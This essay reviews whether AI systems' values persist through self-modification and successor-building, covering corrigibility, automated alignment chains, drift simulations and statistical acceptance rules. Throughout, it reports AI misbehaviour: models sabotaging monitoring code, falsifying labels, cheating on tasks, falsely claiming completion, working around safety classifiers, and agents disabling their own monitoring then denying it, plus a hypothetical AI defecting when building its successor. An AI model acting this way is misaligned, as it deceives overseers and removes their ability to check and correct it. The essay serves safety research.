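A successor twice as effective as the system is worth building only if it is more likely than not to share the system's goals. If it were a hundred times as effective, a chance just above 1 percent would be enough. The system therefore has the least reason to hesitate when the gain in ability is largest, unless a successor with the wrong goals would do active harm by the system's standards.

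Omohundro doubts that anyone could make a system permanently unwilling to improve itself. Even if developers made it averse to changing its own code, it might build a separate agent to run the improved version, or add a new layer on top of its code and change that instead. These workarounds avoid a ban on editing but don't settle whether the improved version can be trusted, since a separate agent would also need the right goals.

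Reluctance to self-modify doesn't require good values, because a misaligned system has as much to lose from an untrustworthy successor as an aligned one. Reluctance in either kind of system could give people time. But a loop that judges changes only by whether they improve ability would continue with whichever versions kept proposing changes. The self-modifying agents tested in 2025 and 2026 kept proposing edits as their instructions required, which suggests that reluctance is not yet slowing self-improvement.

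### A system that wants people to correct it

An agent with slightly wrong values will resist anyone who tries to fix them if it protects its goals. In *Corrigibility* (2017), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposes instead building a corrigible agent, which helps people find out whether they built it correctly, repair it if they did not, stay informed about what it does and remain in control. Christiano would train it to do what its overseer wants now rather than pursue some distant outcome. When the overseer presses the off button, the agent switches off because the overseer wants it to.

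The difference between ordinary and corrigible agents matters most when they design other agents. An ordinary agent wants successors that share its own preferences, so any distortion persists, and grows if later agents also copy their values badly. A corrigible agent wants successors that share the overseer's preferences. It may know these preferences only roughly, but it knows that the overseer wants it to understand them better. Agents that start with different small errors should therefore all move toward what the overseer wants. Christiano calls this a broad basin of attraction, and compares it to walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of on a balance beam.

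On this argument, a system's values only have to be good enough to make it want correction. Christiano thinks this is fairly easy to learn, because predicting that people object to being misled takes much less skill than devising a way to mislead them. But an agent that accepted correction only as a means to its own long-term aims would not qualify, because it and its overseer would become adversaries if their aims differed slightly.

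Carlsmith also thinks an AI that follows instructions safely can tolerate more error than one that pursues long-term outcomes. If a very powerful AI pushes some vision of the future as far as it can, a small flaw in that vision may ruin the result. An instruction-following AI mainly needs to reject certain actions, such as resisting shutdown, in the situations it actually meets, and its reasons for rejecting them could be quite alien. Carlsmith concedes that if such an AI also has long-term aims, it may find a harmful route that its scruples don't cover.

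The main objection is that a system's wish to be corrected might not survive greater ability. Christiano concedes that some small changes to a system's design would destroy that wish, and that much of the argument applies only to situations like those in training. Yudkowsky worries that a system that seemed corrigible while weaker than people might behave quite differently once it became more intelligent and reconsidered corrigibility. Christiano replies that corrigibility would shape how the system reasons, so it would not be a separate principle for the system to reconsider. Whether he is right depends on how future systems work internally, which nobody yet knows.

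*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* extends the objection with an analogy to engineers who must build a new kind of cargo ship but can test it only on a lake. They quickly fix leaks and poor handling. But the ship must survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, and lake tests can't show whether it will. The engineers can still succeed if they understand waves, corrosion and the strength of each part well enough to account for the conditions they can't test.

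An AI's values would face a severe test after ten large research projects in which it has redesigned parts of itself and thought hard about why it does what it does. Developers usually remove a fault by training on examples of it, and they can't tell whether they have removed the cause or taught the system to pass the test. Once they have dealt with every fault they can see, further testing shows them nothing to correct. For instance, a system might defer to an imagined overseer only when it believes the overseer knows more than it does. It would look perfectly corrigible until it came to believe that it knew more than the overseer about everything.

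A corrigible AI could warn people about such flaws, but the essay argues that, like them, it would mostly be guessing about its future self. Making the changes slowly, with training at each stage, would not help much if an AI more able than its overseers found it preferred not to be corrected and kept quiet about it. The essay concludes that this route is almost certain to fail, though it acknowledges that searching for hidden flaws can lead people to overestimate them. The essay's weakest point is its assumption that people's understanding will hardly improve along the way.

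Accepting edits only when they raise a capability score removes much of the basin's benefit. A corrigible agent might notice that an earlier edit removed a safeguard and propose restoring it, but the rule would reject the repair for lowering the score. The agent would have to combine the repair with an edit that raised the score by more than the repair lowered it, or tell a person.

Direct evidence is scarce. Max Harms proposed in 2024 that developers should make corrigibility an AI's only goal, so that no other goal gives it reasons to resist correction. According to Robert Wiblin's interview with Harms, essentially no experiments have followed. OpenAI's training on beneficial traits had encouraging results, but openness to correction was only one of the 15 traits. Roesner and Kohno's agents left an insecure instruction in place when no test penalized it. But nobody had trained them to look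 for such faults on people's behalf, so this is stronger evidence against an automatic pull toward good values than against Christiano's proposal.

### People who take part in every step

Byrnes considers three reasons to hope that an AI's values will hold as it keeps generating ideas, selecting among them and building on the results. One is that people will stay involved and judge each new option. Byrnes thinks this hope accounts for much of the optimism about alignment, but he does not expect people's involvement to last. With people still doing most of the selecting and building, as in early 2025, AI tools might make alignment researchers 50 percent more productive. He thinks a tenfold gain would require an AI that works by itself, which is the kind of AI the research is supposed to make safe.

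Self-modifying agents have since taken a step in that direction. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a benchmark to select new versions and accumulates the results in an archive, without a person judging each version.

Byrnes's next reason for hope is that good motives might persist even when an AI works alone. He has doubts about this, and he also argues that an obedient AI might not be enough. For example, governments fund research on dangerous viruses, and he considers its risks wildly out of proportion to its benefits. An AI that only did what the funders wanted would help them. To talk them out of it, the AI would have to use its own judgment, which it could not have learned from the preferences it was arguing against. So even if an AI learns what people want, that is little reason to expect good advice from it in such a case.

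The remaining reason is that developers can do better than the fictional designer Ev, for instance by giving an AI an explicit desire for what they want. Byrnes does not think this is certain to fail, but the desire would have to keep its intended meaning without correction through repeated discoveries, each of which might change how the AI understands the world. He knows of no historical precedent for that and leans toward pessimism.

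He also mentions an option he calls a cop-out, which is to give AI systems social and moral drives like our own and accept whatever they come to value. People already entrust the future to each new generation without knowing what it will choose. But this approach would not preserve any particular value, so it would be of little use to developers who want an agent to keep asking before it deletes a file.

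Of these proposals, only continued human involvement corrects the system from outside. It also means no longer accepting changes on capability alone, because a person can reject a change for its effect on values. A person who approves whatever raises the score provides no such correction. SICA's review committee read every change and still let insecure ones through.

This arrangement can work even if the system's values are fairly poor, as long as the system does not hide its faults and people understand what they see. It is encouraging that in the experiments with simulated people, even limited supervision prevented much of the loss of safety. People also need to remain able to undo changes. Pu and colleagues warn that oversight could become ineffective if a system can revise its own auditing and rollback procedures.

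### AI systems that align their successors

If people cannot keep up, they could have AI systems do the checking and the research behind it. Carlsmith argues for this use of AI labor in *AI for AI safety* and focuses on alignment research in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). When AI is advancing quickly, human researchers may be too few and too slow, while an AI as good as the best of them could do a great deal of work in a short time. Carlsmith favors starting with experiments, because people can check their results more easily than conceptual arguments. He also thinks it plausible that AI systems would be reliable enough for much of this work if they followed instructions about as safely as present models do.

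*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, describes how such a chain might run. People first establish that Agent 0 is not scheming, that is, not secretly pursuing aims of its own. Agent 0 then helps them work out how to align Agent 1 and how likely Agent 1 is to be scheming. If the risk looks low enough, they deploy Agent 1, which does the same for Agent 2. Each agent is only a little more capable than the last, so its predecessor should be able to do the research needed to align and assess it. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* also considers partial deference, in which people rely on AI systems only in areas that are hard to check and do the rest of the work themselves.

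An AI whose values are slightly off may do slightly biased research. In an interview with Qureshi, Owain Evans describes an example. When users asked Claude how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst, it gave lower estimates if they said they might invest in Anthropic, but not if they mentioned Google or OpenAI. It did not disclose the bias. A similar bias in an AI's estimate of its successor's safety would be hard to spot. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* also lists case studies of cruder failures from July 2026, in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code and falsified labels meant for monitoring AI.

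Whether such errors compound depends on what each generation does with the errors it inherits. If it corrects a fixed share of them, the total levels off, as in the model of repeated change. Suppose instead that each generation adds one unit of error and its flawed judgment increases the inherited error by 10%. The total is then about 57 units after 20 generations and about 440 after 40, compared with 20 and 40 if each generation passed on the inherited error unchanged. Christiano's argument implies that errors will shrink, but it assumes that each researcher wants to find them.

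Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if every agent meant well. Nobody can safely measure alignment by giving an AI the chance to do serious harm, so researchers must use substitutes such as honesty tests and judge how much the results mean, which people often get wrong. Agents that learn from human approval will make the mistakes that people tend to miss, along with some that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under study that it is being tested.

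Combining the evidence is also difficult. Suppose people begin with even odds that Agent 1 is scheming, and ten papers each halve those odds. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1 percent. If all ten rest on the same mistaken idea of how AI systems behave, they provide almost no evidence, and the probability stays close to 50 percent. Agents that share weights and training data are especially likely to share assumptions. AI debate, in which two systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge, does not yet solve this problem, because it works best when a conclusion follows from steps that people can check separately.

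Some of these errors are already common. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45 percent of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished a task in 29 percent of samples. Many such errors are still easy to catch. In most sciences, later work would expose the ones that are missed, but in alignment research the first sign of a mistake could be the release of a misaligned system. A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* adds that developers doing capability research can measure revenue and recover from most failures, advantages that alignment research lacks.

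This plan would also fail if people accepted successors based only on capability. AI researchers might find a way to restore a lost value, but their findings have to affect which successor people accept. The first agent doesn't need perfect values, but it does have to report evidence honestly, including evidence against itself. Good behavior on ordinary work may not show that it will. In the discussion of Joshua Clymer's essay *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?*, one participant imagines an AI that plans to do six-month tasks safely and defect only when asked to create its successor, though the participant thinks such a plan might be detectable.

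How quickly errors build up also depends on which misaligned systems people catch. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal (2025), in *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, consider the hypothesis that an aligned system will eventually become misaligned if people change it often enough, even if they select for alignment using fixed, imperfect measures. They simulated 10,000 agents that each had some chance of becoming misaligned at every step. The simulation removed the misaligned agents it could detect and replaced them with aligned ones that resembled the rest of the population. Alignment still declined because undetectable misaligned agents stayed. The decline slowed over time because the agents most prone to drift tended to get caught early. Alignment fell about as much between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100. With fewer stable agents at the start, much more misalignment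 built up before the decline slowed.

AI labor could help or hurt in this race. More capable systems may hide misalignment better, and longer memories give them more opportunities to change. But they can also look for drift and improve the tools that detect it. Clymer and colleagues think the hypothesis is probably false for current language-model agents. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, was not trained to be honest or harmless, yet its written reasoning appears mostly benign. They think it is too early to say whether the same will be true of more powerful systems.

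## What changes when values are tested at every step?

People and AI systems can correct a fault in a successor only if they detect it. Developers would have to test values as well as ability at every step to catch such faults before a change takes effect. The strictest proposed test is a mathematical proof.

### A machine that needs a proof before it changes

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program with two parts that run at the same time. One part interacts with the outside world. The other searches for proofs about the program itself, starting from axioms that describe the computer, the program's code, the environment and a utility function, which measures how well the machine is doing. A typical utility function is the total reward expected over the rest of the machine's life.

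The search pairs possible rewrites with proofs. When a proof shows that making a rewrite now leads to higher utility than leaving the program alone, the machine makes it. The rewrite may replace anything, including the part that searches for proofs. A program left alone would keep searching and might find something better, so the proof has to show that the rewrite is worth more than waiting.

The machine can even change its utility function, but only after proving that the new one is better by the old one's standard. If the utility function gives enough weight to asking before deleting files, the machine can't drop that habit just because no benchmark measures it. Small losses can't build up either, because every step has to be a gain. The proof also covers every situation the axioms allow, so in principle it addresses poor generalization too.

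This approach helps with a language model only if someone can write the model's values as a utility function, because the proof requires one. A coding agent's habit of asking before it deletes a file depends on weights that also store everything else the model has learned, and people can observe the habit only in the agent's behavior. A utility function that captured this habit would need exact definitions of an owner, a permission and a serious loss.

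Developers could write a simpler utility function, but the proofs would then preserve any mistakes in it. In one of Schmidhuber's example axioms, total reward rises by 3 whenever two bits of memory that only outside input can change are both 1. A machine with that goal would keep trying to get both bits set to 1, however many times it rewrote itself and whatever its developers had meant the bits to represent.

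An earlier method by Schmidhuber relied on measurement instead. From time to time, it undid self-modifications that had not led to a lasting acceleration in reward. Today's self-modifying agents also rely on measurement, and a practical test of their values would have to do the same.

### How small losses add up

Suppose a coding agent always asks before it destroys data, and the value test allows each successor to ask up to 1 percent less often than its predecessor. If every successor uses the full allowance, the agent asks only about 37 percent of the time after 100 steps, even though every successor passes the test. The table shows how much of the original behavior remains under different allowances.

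| Loss allowed per step | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |

A small allowance is hard to enforce because tests are noisy. Suppose an agent asks 95 percent of the time and its successor asks 1 percent less often. Researchers would need about 7,000 independent test cases per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. After 20 such drops, they would need fewer than 50 cases per version to detect the difference from the original.

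The same thing happens with abilities. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026), agents revised their written skills for 30 rounds without feedback. The share of tasks that GPT-5.6-Luna solved fell from 39.9 to 26.7 percent, an average of less than half a point per round. Results with the same skill varied by about 4 points between full evaluations, so comparing neighboring versions could easily have missed the decline. Comparing the last version with the original revealed it in all 16 evaluations. Restoring lost material that went beyond the model's own assumptions recovered 10.4 of the 13.2 points. Constraints that go against a model's default habits might be similarly easy to lose.

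Medical software has this problem too. In a 2021 study on approving updates to prediction models, Feng and colleagues examined "bio-creep", the gradual deterioration that can occur when each new version only has to be about as good as the one before (cited in Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025, *Statistical Gödel Machines*).

The remedy is to compare each successor with the original as well as with its predecessor. If *v* is the score on a set of value tests, *p*₀ the original agent, *q* the candidate and *t* the total loss that developers will tolerate, the rule requires

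*v*(*q*) ≥ *v*(*p*₀) − *t*.

The measured loss then never exceeds *t*, however many steps there are. Comparing the agent with its predecessor still helps find the change that caused the damage. If developers deliberately improve the agent's values, they should also update the standard, but the agent should not be able to update it.

*ReSI* (2026), a method for repeatedly improving a model's safety, uses limits of this kind. In each round, it attacks the current model to find weaknesses, tries several kinds of safety training and produces a new model. According to Pu and colleagues, it considers only candidates that still follow instructions and comply with harmless requests well enough compared with the initial model, then chooses the one with the largest gain in safety. This is nearly the reverse of accepting models based on capability alone. But because the limits protect some abilities,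 we can't tell from the results whether those abilities would have lasted without protection. The four models it improved also went through only one to three accepted rounds each.

Comparing a new version with the original can still miss a loss that takes longer to appear than the test lasts. Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which the measured score rises from 0 to *k* while the true score falls from 2*k* to *k*. The measured score is the number of tasks a program solves within a time limit, and the true score is the number it would eventually solve. With *k* at 10, the first version solves 20 tasks, all too slowly to count, and the last solves 10, all in time. Moser and colleagues recommend using a short limit for speed and occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer one. A test of values could likewise include an occasional, much longer task.

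### SAHOO's comparison with the starting model

*SAHOO*, which appeared in March 2026, puts the comparison with the original into practice. The researchers gave the language model Qwen3-8B 189 tasks, divided equally among standard tests of programming, mathematics and truthfulness. In each cycle, feedback on the model's answer went into a prompt asking for a better one, for up to 20 cycles. An index measured how far the output had moved from the starting model's:

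drift = 0.38 × meaning + 0.12 × vocabulary + 0.21 × format + 0.29 × distribution.

The first term turns each of two answers into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measures how far apart the lists are. The second compares how often words occur, the third compares features such as length and layout, and the last compares whole collections of answers. The researchers set the weights and a threshold of 0.44 using 18 practice tasks for which people had judged whether the answers had drifted. A run stopped if the index exceeded the threshold.

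| Tasks | Score at start | Score at end | Average drift | Broken constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.672 | 0.795 | 0.320 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 0 |
| Truthfulness | 0.678 | 0.704 | 0.354 | 170 |

Drift rose at first and leveled off after three to five cycles. In the truthfulness tasks, 91 of the 170 violations were fabrications and 48 were cases of overconfidence. The constraints that were never violated were ones a program can check, such as the requirement that code be valid.

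The leveling off is weak evidence that something was pulling the model back toward its original values. The feedback listed broken constraints and asked the model to fix them, and the threshold ended runs that drifted too far. There is also little reason to change an answer once it is correct. The researchers expect that drift would have been worse without the safeguards, but did not run that comparison. They also give conflicting figures for the share of tasks that settled within 20 cycles, 27.5 percent in one place and 91.5 percent in another.

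A more basic limitation is that the index compares text. It can count a much better answer as drift because the text looks different, and it could miss an agent's failure to ask for permission because leaving out one request would hardly change a long record of its work. The researchers acknowledge that their method can't detect a fault the starting model already had, and that it depends on constraints people can state explicitly. Their cycles mostly revise answers, so the experiment is closer to repeated editing than to a chain of successors that inherit lasting changes.

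### How many mistakes can a long run afford?

A loop that tests hundreds of proposals on the same few questions will accept some that score well only by luck. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured how often this happens when small language models revise their own instructions. The models answered 40 mathematics questions after every edit, and a separate set of 120 questions showed whether the accepted edits had helped.

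In one experiment, the instructions contained a harmful line, and removing it brought a large improvement. A rule that kept every edit with a higher score accepted about three edits per run, and 30 to 42 percent of those brought no real improvement. In another experiment, no real improvement was available, but the rule still accepted 13 to 21 edits per run. The weakest model's accuracy fell by 4.9 points. In the selection model, each useless edit would shift values at random, so an agent's values could drift without the agent becoming more capable.

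PACE replaces this rule with a betting game. Both versions answer the same questions. A question counts only if exactly one version gets it right, and that version wins the question. The stake starts at 1, grows by half when the new version wins, and shrinks by half when it loses. PACE accepts the edit if the stake reaches 20, which takes eight wins in a row, or ten wins and one loss. If the new version is no better, the stake has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20, however often researchers check the results. In the first experiment, PACE accepted only the edit that removed the harmful line.

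This guarantee covers one proposal at a time. If 100 useless proposals each had an independent 5 percent chance of passing, five would pass on average, and the chance that none passed would be less than 1 percent.

Wu and colleagues instead set an error budget for the whole run. One version of their method, called SGM, divides a total risk of 5 percent so that test number *k* receives

0.05 / (*k* × (*k* + 1)).

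The first test may use 2.5 percentage points of risk, the second about 0.8 and the hundredth only about 0.0005. The total never exceeds 5 percent, however many tests follow. The hundredth test's limit is about 10,000 times stricter than a constant 5 percent standard, but meeting it takes only about four times as many wins in a row. With PACE's stakes, the hundredth proposal would need 31 instead of eight.

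In 2,000 simulated runs on a numerical problem, a quick screening test accepted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5 percent of runs, while SGM accepted none. SGM needed about nine times as many comparisons. A separate 5 percent limit for each test worked equally well in these runs and needed slightly fewer comparisons. Strict standards can also block real improvements. In another simulation, a modest but real improvement had a 29 percent chance of passing at the 5 percent standard, but only a 5 percent chance at the stricter standard for the tenth test.

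Developers could use the same statistics to protect values, but they would have to decide where to place the burden of proof. A rule that rejects a successor only when there is strong evidence of harm will let small losses through, while one that demands strong evidence that nothing has been lost will reject many harmless changes, including some repairs. Wu and colleagues also point out that no budget can make up for a badly chosen objective or an evaluator that has changed.

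### When the evaluator changes too

Many kinds of work have no reliable score. In *Who Grades the Grader?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore let an evaluator develop alongside the skills it judged. The evaluator combined small detectors for particular faults, and they checked it against ten reference examples and a second set of examples it never learned from. With these checks, the skills improved 88 to 110 percent as much as they did when judged against correct answers or the best available scoring guide.

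Without the anchors, the evaluator became useless. Pu and colleagues note that in the report-writing task, it eventually passed almost everything, while a separate score for the skills improved. This is evidence that an evaluator needs fixed reference points, but not that every changing evaluator fails. Even with the anchors, the skills at one stage exploited the report scores, and it took an independent judge to reveal this. Adding one detector fixed the fault.

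An evaluator can also approve more and more wrong answers when it shares the system's mistakes. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) describes a study in which a judge's pass rate rose from 72 to 94 percent while true accuracy stayed at 20 percent. Judges from other model families and a strict panel of three accepted many of the same errors, so adding judges may not be enough.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) also develops agents and evaluators together, checking each new evaluator against a fixed reference. But the panel that scored its theorem-proving agent included the system's own grader. Without that grader, the agent scored 4.03, about the same as the 4.08 scored by a human-designed system.

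A test that never changes can miss faults that successors develop and its designers did not anticipate. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends keeping old tests when adding new ones and rescoring saved versions with both. If an unchanged agent gets a different score from the new evaluator, the difference comes from the evaluator, whereas a different score for a successor from the old evaluator, under the same conditions, reflects a change in the agent.

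### What can a passed value test tell developers?

If an agent passes 300 independent tests of its values without a failure, developers can be about 95 percent confident that it would fail less than 1 percent of the time in similar situations. The same arithmetic applies to tests of ability, but the two kinds of test support different conclusions about situations unlike the tests.

If Soares is right, a good score on new programming tasks reflects general skills that will also help with other work, while a good score on value tests may reflect only the cases tested, which might involve files but not databases. Developers should therefore trust a value score less than a capability score when an agent takes on new kinds of work, even if both come from equally large tests. If the acceptance rule includes a value test, a second set of value tests that never influences acceptance would show whether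 any improvement extends beyond the first test.

Critics can reasonably answer that if values usually belong to a broad character, a modest sample of situations can reveal a good deal about it. OpenAI's training on conversations about health improved behavior on other subjects, and training on insecure code damaged behavior far from programming. Critics can also cite Millidge's argument that judging is easier than doing, which suggests that evaluators may recognize a bad outcome in a situation the agent has only just learned to reach. And when a system changes in small steps, developers can write new tests as its abilities grow.

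This answer is convincing for faults that show up widely, but less so for narrow ones, such as the bad advice that appeared only when questions mentioned the sea. It also depends on an agent behaving the same way in a test as it does elsewhere.

### Alignment tests before release

Frontier developers train new models for alignment as well as ability, and they test alignment before accepting a model for release. Their published results therefore come from a process that includes correction.

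In April 2026, Anthropic reported a striking leap in ability from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of the new model's system card (the report on its abilities and safety), Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far by a significant margin. But the company also judged that the model probably posed the greatest alignment risk of any it had released, because a more capable model can do more harm on the rare occasions when it misbehaves.

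Alignment did not steadily improve or worsen in later models. In June, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 showed little misaligned behavior, about as much as Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 showed less than Mythos 5 but slightly more than Claude Opus 5. Mythos 5.1 did better on some behaviors and worse on others, which an overall score would not show. It was less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task, but somewhat more willing than Opus 5 to help with misuse and to believe claims of authorization that it couldn't check.

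These results favor the critics' view that developers can keep values roughly on course, since steady erosion would have produced a different pattern. But they are weaker evidence than a comparison with a fixed original would be, because each assessment compared the new model with a different set of recent ones. Anthropic reported alignment risk for its latest model, Mythos 5.2, as a change from an earlier assessment, according to the contents list of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

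What a test measures can also change when models learn to recognize it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compares how often models internally treated an audit as a test and let this influence a real choice. An investigator used tools for reading a model's internal activity, and a judge scored the results. Signs of such influence appeared in 32 percent of audit records for Opus 5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1, 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 43 percent for Mythos 5.2. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of whether this awareness made behavior look better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, two models with equal scores may not be equally aligned in ordinary use.

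Monitoring real work also catches faults that matter for self-improvement. Inside Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 occasionally worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what a user had authorized. A self-improving system would need to leave such safeguards alone.

OpenAI's results can't be compared directly with Anthropic's. The GPT-5.5 figure is the rate of a single fault, falsely reporting finished work, while Anthropic's overall results compare its own models on a broad audit. OpenAI had also published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents by 16 October 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Most dated from May or June. The cases help explain how agents fail, but their number depends on how many agents were running and how many failures people noticed, so it can't show whether alignment is getting better or worse.

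### Do internal changes get the same tests?

AI agents now do much of the work that comes before a release. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed without help 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they were given, twice the share in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for serving models to users. These figures don't show how many of the resulting changes anyone tested for effects on a model's values.

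Suppose agents make 1,000 lasting changes to training code, data and monitoring between two releases. A test of the finished model measures only their combined effect, and only on the behavior it samples. If the model fails, developers still have to find which changes caused the failure. Even if it passes, a weakened monitor or a faulty data filter may remain in place and affect the next model.

In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*). One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI thought the agents might simply have been too persistent, but it had no explanation that it found satisfactory. Whatever the reason, such changes undermine the main condition of Wu and colleagues' guarantee, that the system cannot bypass or rewrite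 the part that checks it.

Developers could treat internal changes more like releases. They could require separate approval for any edit to the monitors and value tests, keep both out of the agents' reach, and test models for alignment before giving them research work. Fully testing every small edit would be slow, so developers would probably have to reserve the strictest checks for changes to training, data and oversight.

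In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed requiring an earlier check by law. A developer with a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei also wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training, but he opposes a general pause.

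The wait would apply before a model starts to shape its successor, whereas a release test can come after months of internal use. The wait alone would limit such generations to four to six a year. How much it protected values would depend on what evaluators did during that time and whether they could still reject the model at the end.

The law's definition of "much stronger" would also matter. If only a doubling of some measure of ability counted, and each model was 20 percent stronger than the one before, four generations would more than double ability without triggering the wait. To prevent this, regulators would have to compare each model with the last one that had gone through the wait.
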